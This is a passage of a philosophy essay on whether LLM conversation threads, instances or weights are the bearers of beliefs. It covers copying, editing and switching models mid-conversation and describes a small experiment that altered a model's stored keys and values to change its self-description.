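The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that a thing can be spread over many machines and still be real. Its example, taken from Chalmers, is Amazon's online shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world but is still one cart that you can put things in. The post also argues that the doctors are too unlike the model, because they have different brains and different pasts, while two copies of a model have the same weights and, once they have the transcript, the same history. If the second doctor had a brain in exactly the same state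 as the first and an identical history of experience, the comparison would be fair, but it would be much less obvious that the patient had a new doctor.

The activations are undetermined largely because the software chooses each token partly at random. The post imagines someone who lists a few things to do, gives each a probability and goes for a walk because a random draw picked it. That person is still the same person after the draw.

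Birch also describes current models as sending each query to one of many separately trained sub-networks, so that different sub-networks could handle different turns of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe less separation in these "mixture of experts" models. Each block selects a sub-network for each token, every sub-network reads and adds to the same running activations, and all tokens share the attention layers.

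Beckmann and Butlin's main reply is that attention streams connect the steps far more richly than a transcript could. This works well within one server, but less well when a conversation moves to another. The stored keys and values are bulky, so services usually don't send them to the new server, which rebuilds them by running the transcript through the weights again. Birch may therefore be right that only the transcript passes between servers. With the same weights, however, the transcript is enough to recreate almost exactly the same activations.

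Philosophers have long asked whether a rebuilt mind is the same mind. In Derek Parfit's version, a machine destroys your body and makes an exact replica on Mars. Parfit held that what matters survives if the replica continues your memories, intentions and character, whatever causes them to continue. Birch thinks a conversation has too little of this continuity to preserve anyone's identity.

Birch is mainly worried about people who take a chatbot for a friend or a romantic partner. A change of mind about the minister may need less than such a relationship does. The later state has to depend in the right way on the earlier one and on the report, and it does, since the model drafts the letter to B because of what it read at t1. A thread could be far too limited to be a friend or partner and still last long enough to replace one answer with another on good evidence.

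### Copied, edited and continued conversations

Suppose the user copies the conversation just after t1. In one copy, the user adds an official notice that the report was a mistake, and the model goes back to A. In the other, the model continues with B. Chalmers's definition lets one instance have two successors, so there are two threads with a common beginning. It is unclear whether one believer or two read the report, just as it is unclear which of Hedden's two copies, if either, is the traveller from New York. We can still describe each branch without settling how many believers there were. Both contain a change of mind at t1, and one contains a second change, also for a good reason. If the weights are the believer, copying the conversation does not change the believer.

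Smolin and Wilder suggest that experiments of this kind can help decide which candidate has the belief. They copied models after a stretch of reasoning and measured how closely the copies' degrees of belief agreed. The reasoning itself changed those beliefs, so they conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish one instance's beliefs from the base model's. They don't claim to have settled which has the belief.

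Edits to the context are a harder case for the thread view. If the user deletes the report, the next context is no longer the sum of the previous context, message and reply. Read strictly, Chalmers's definition implies that the thread has ended and a new one has begun. But it implies the same if the user corrects a typing error, which is hard to believe. If we relax the definition so that a thread can survive small edits, it may survive the deletion too, and then it has lost its belief about B without having a reason to give it up. Otto would lose a belief in the same way if someone tore a page out of his notebook.

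Beckmann and Butlin changed a model's character partway through a conversation without changing the text. They used a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to talk as if it were conscious, and altered the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies, pushing them towards the ordinary assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. The experiment was small, preliminary and limited to one model, but it suggests that two conversations with the same transcript can sustain different characters, so a thread can't simply be its transcript. If a service moved the edited conversation to another server and rebuilt the keys and values from the text, the edit should disappear.

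The answers differ most when a different model takes over the conversation. On Chalmers's view, the thread continues and so does the believer. Beckmann and Butlin think that a second mind begins, because the new model can't use the old one's keys and values and has to process the transcript with its own weights. If the switch came after "His hunger" in the rhyming line, the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Keeling and Street think that the character can survive if the new model is similar enough to carry on its beliefs and manner. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, a role that one man after another takes over. Congdon imagines switching between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and expects that the text would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that threads, if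 they exist, exist only on the scale of single tokens.

The belief about B should survive a switch better than the plan for the rhyme, because the new model can read the report in the transcript. But the new model may hold the belief more or less firmly, since different models in the coin experiments weighted the same summary very differently. If the new model's training ended after B took office, it may name B with or without the report. The user would then see the same answer before and after the switch, but deleting the report would no longer change the answer back to A.
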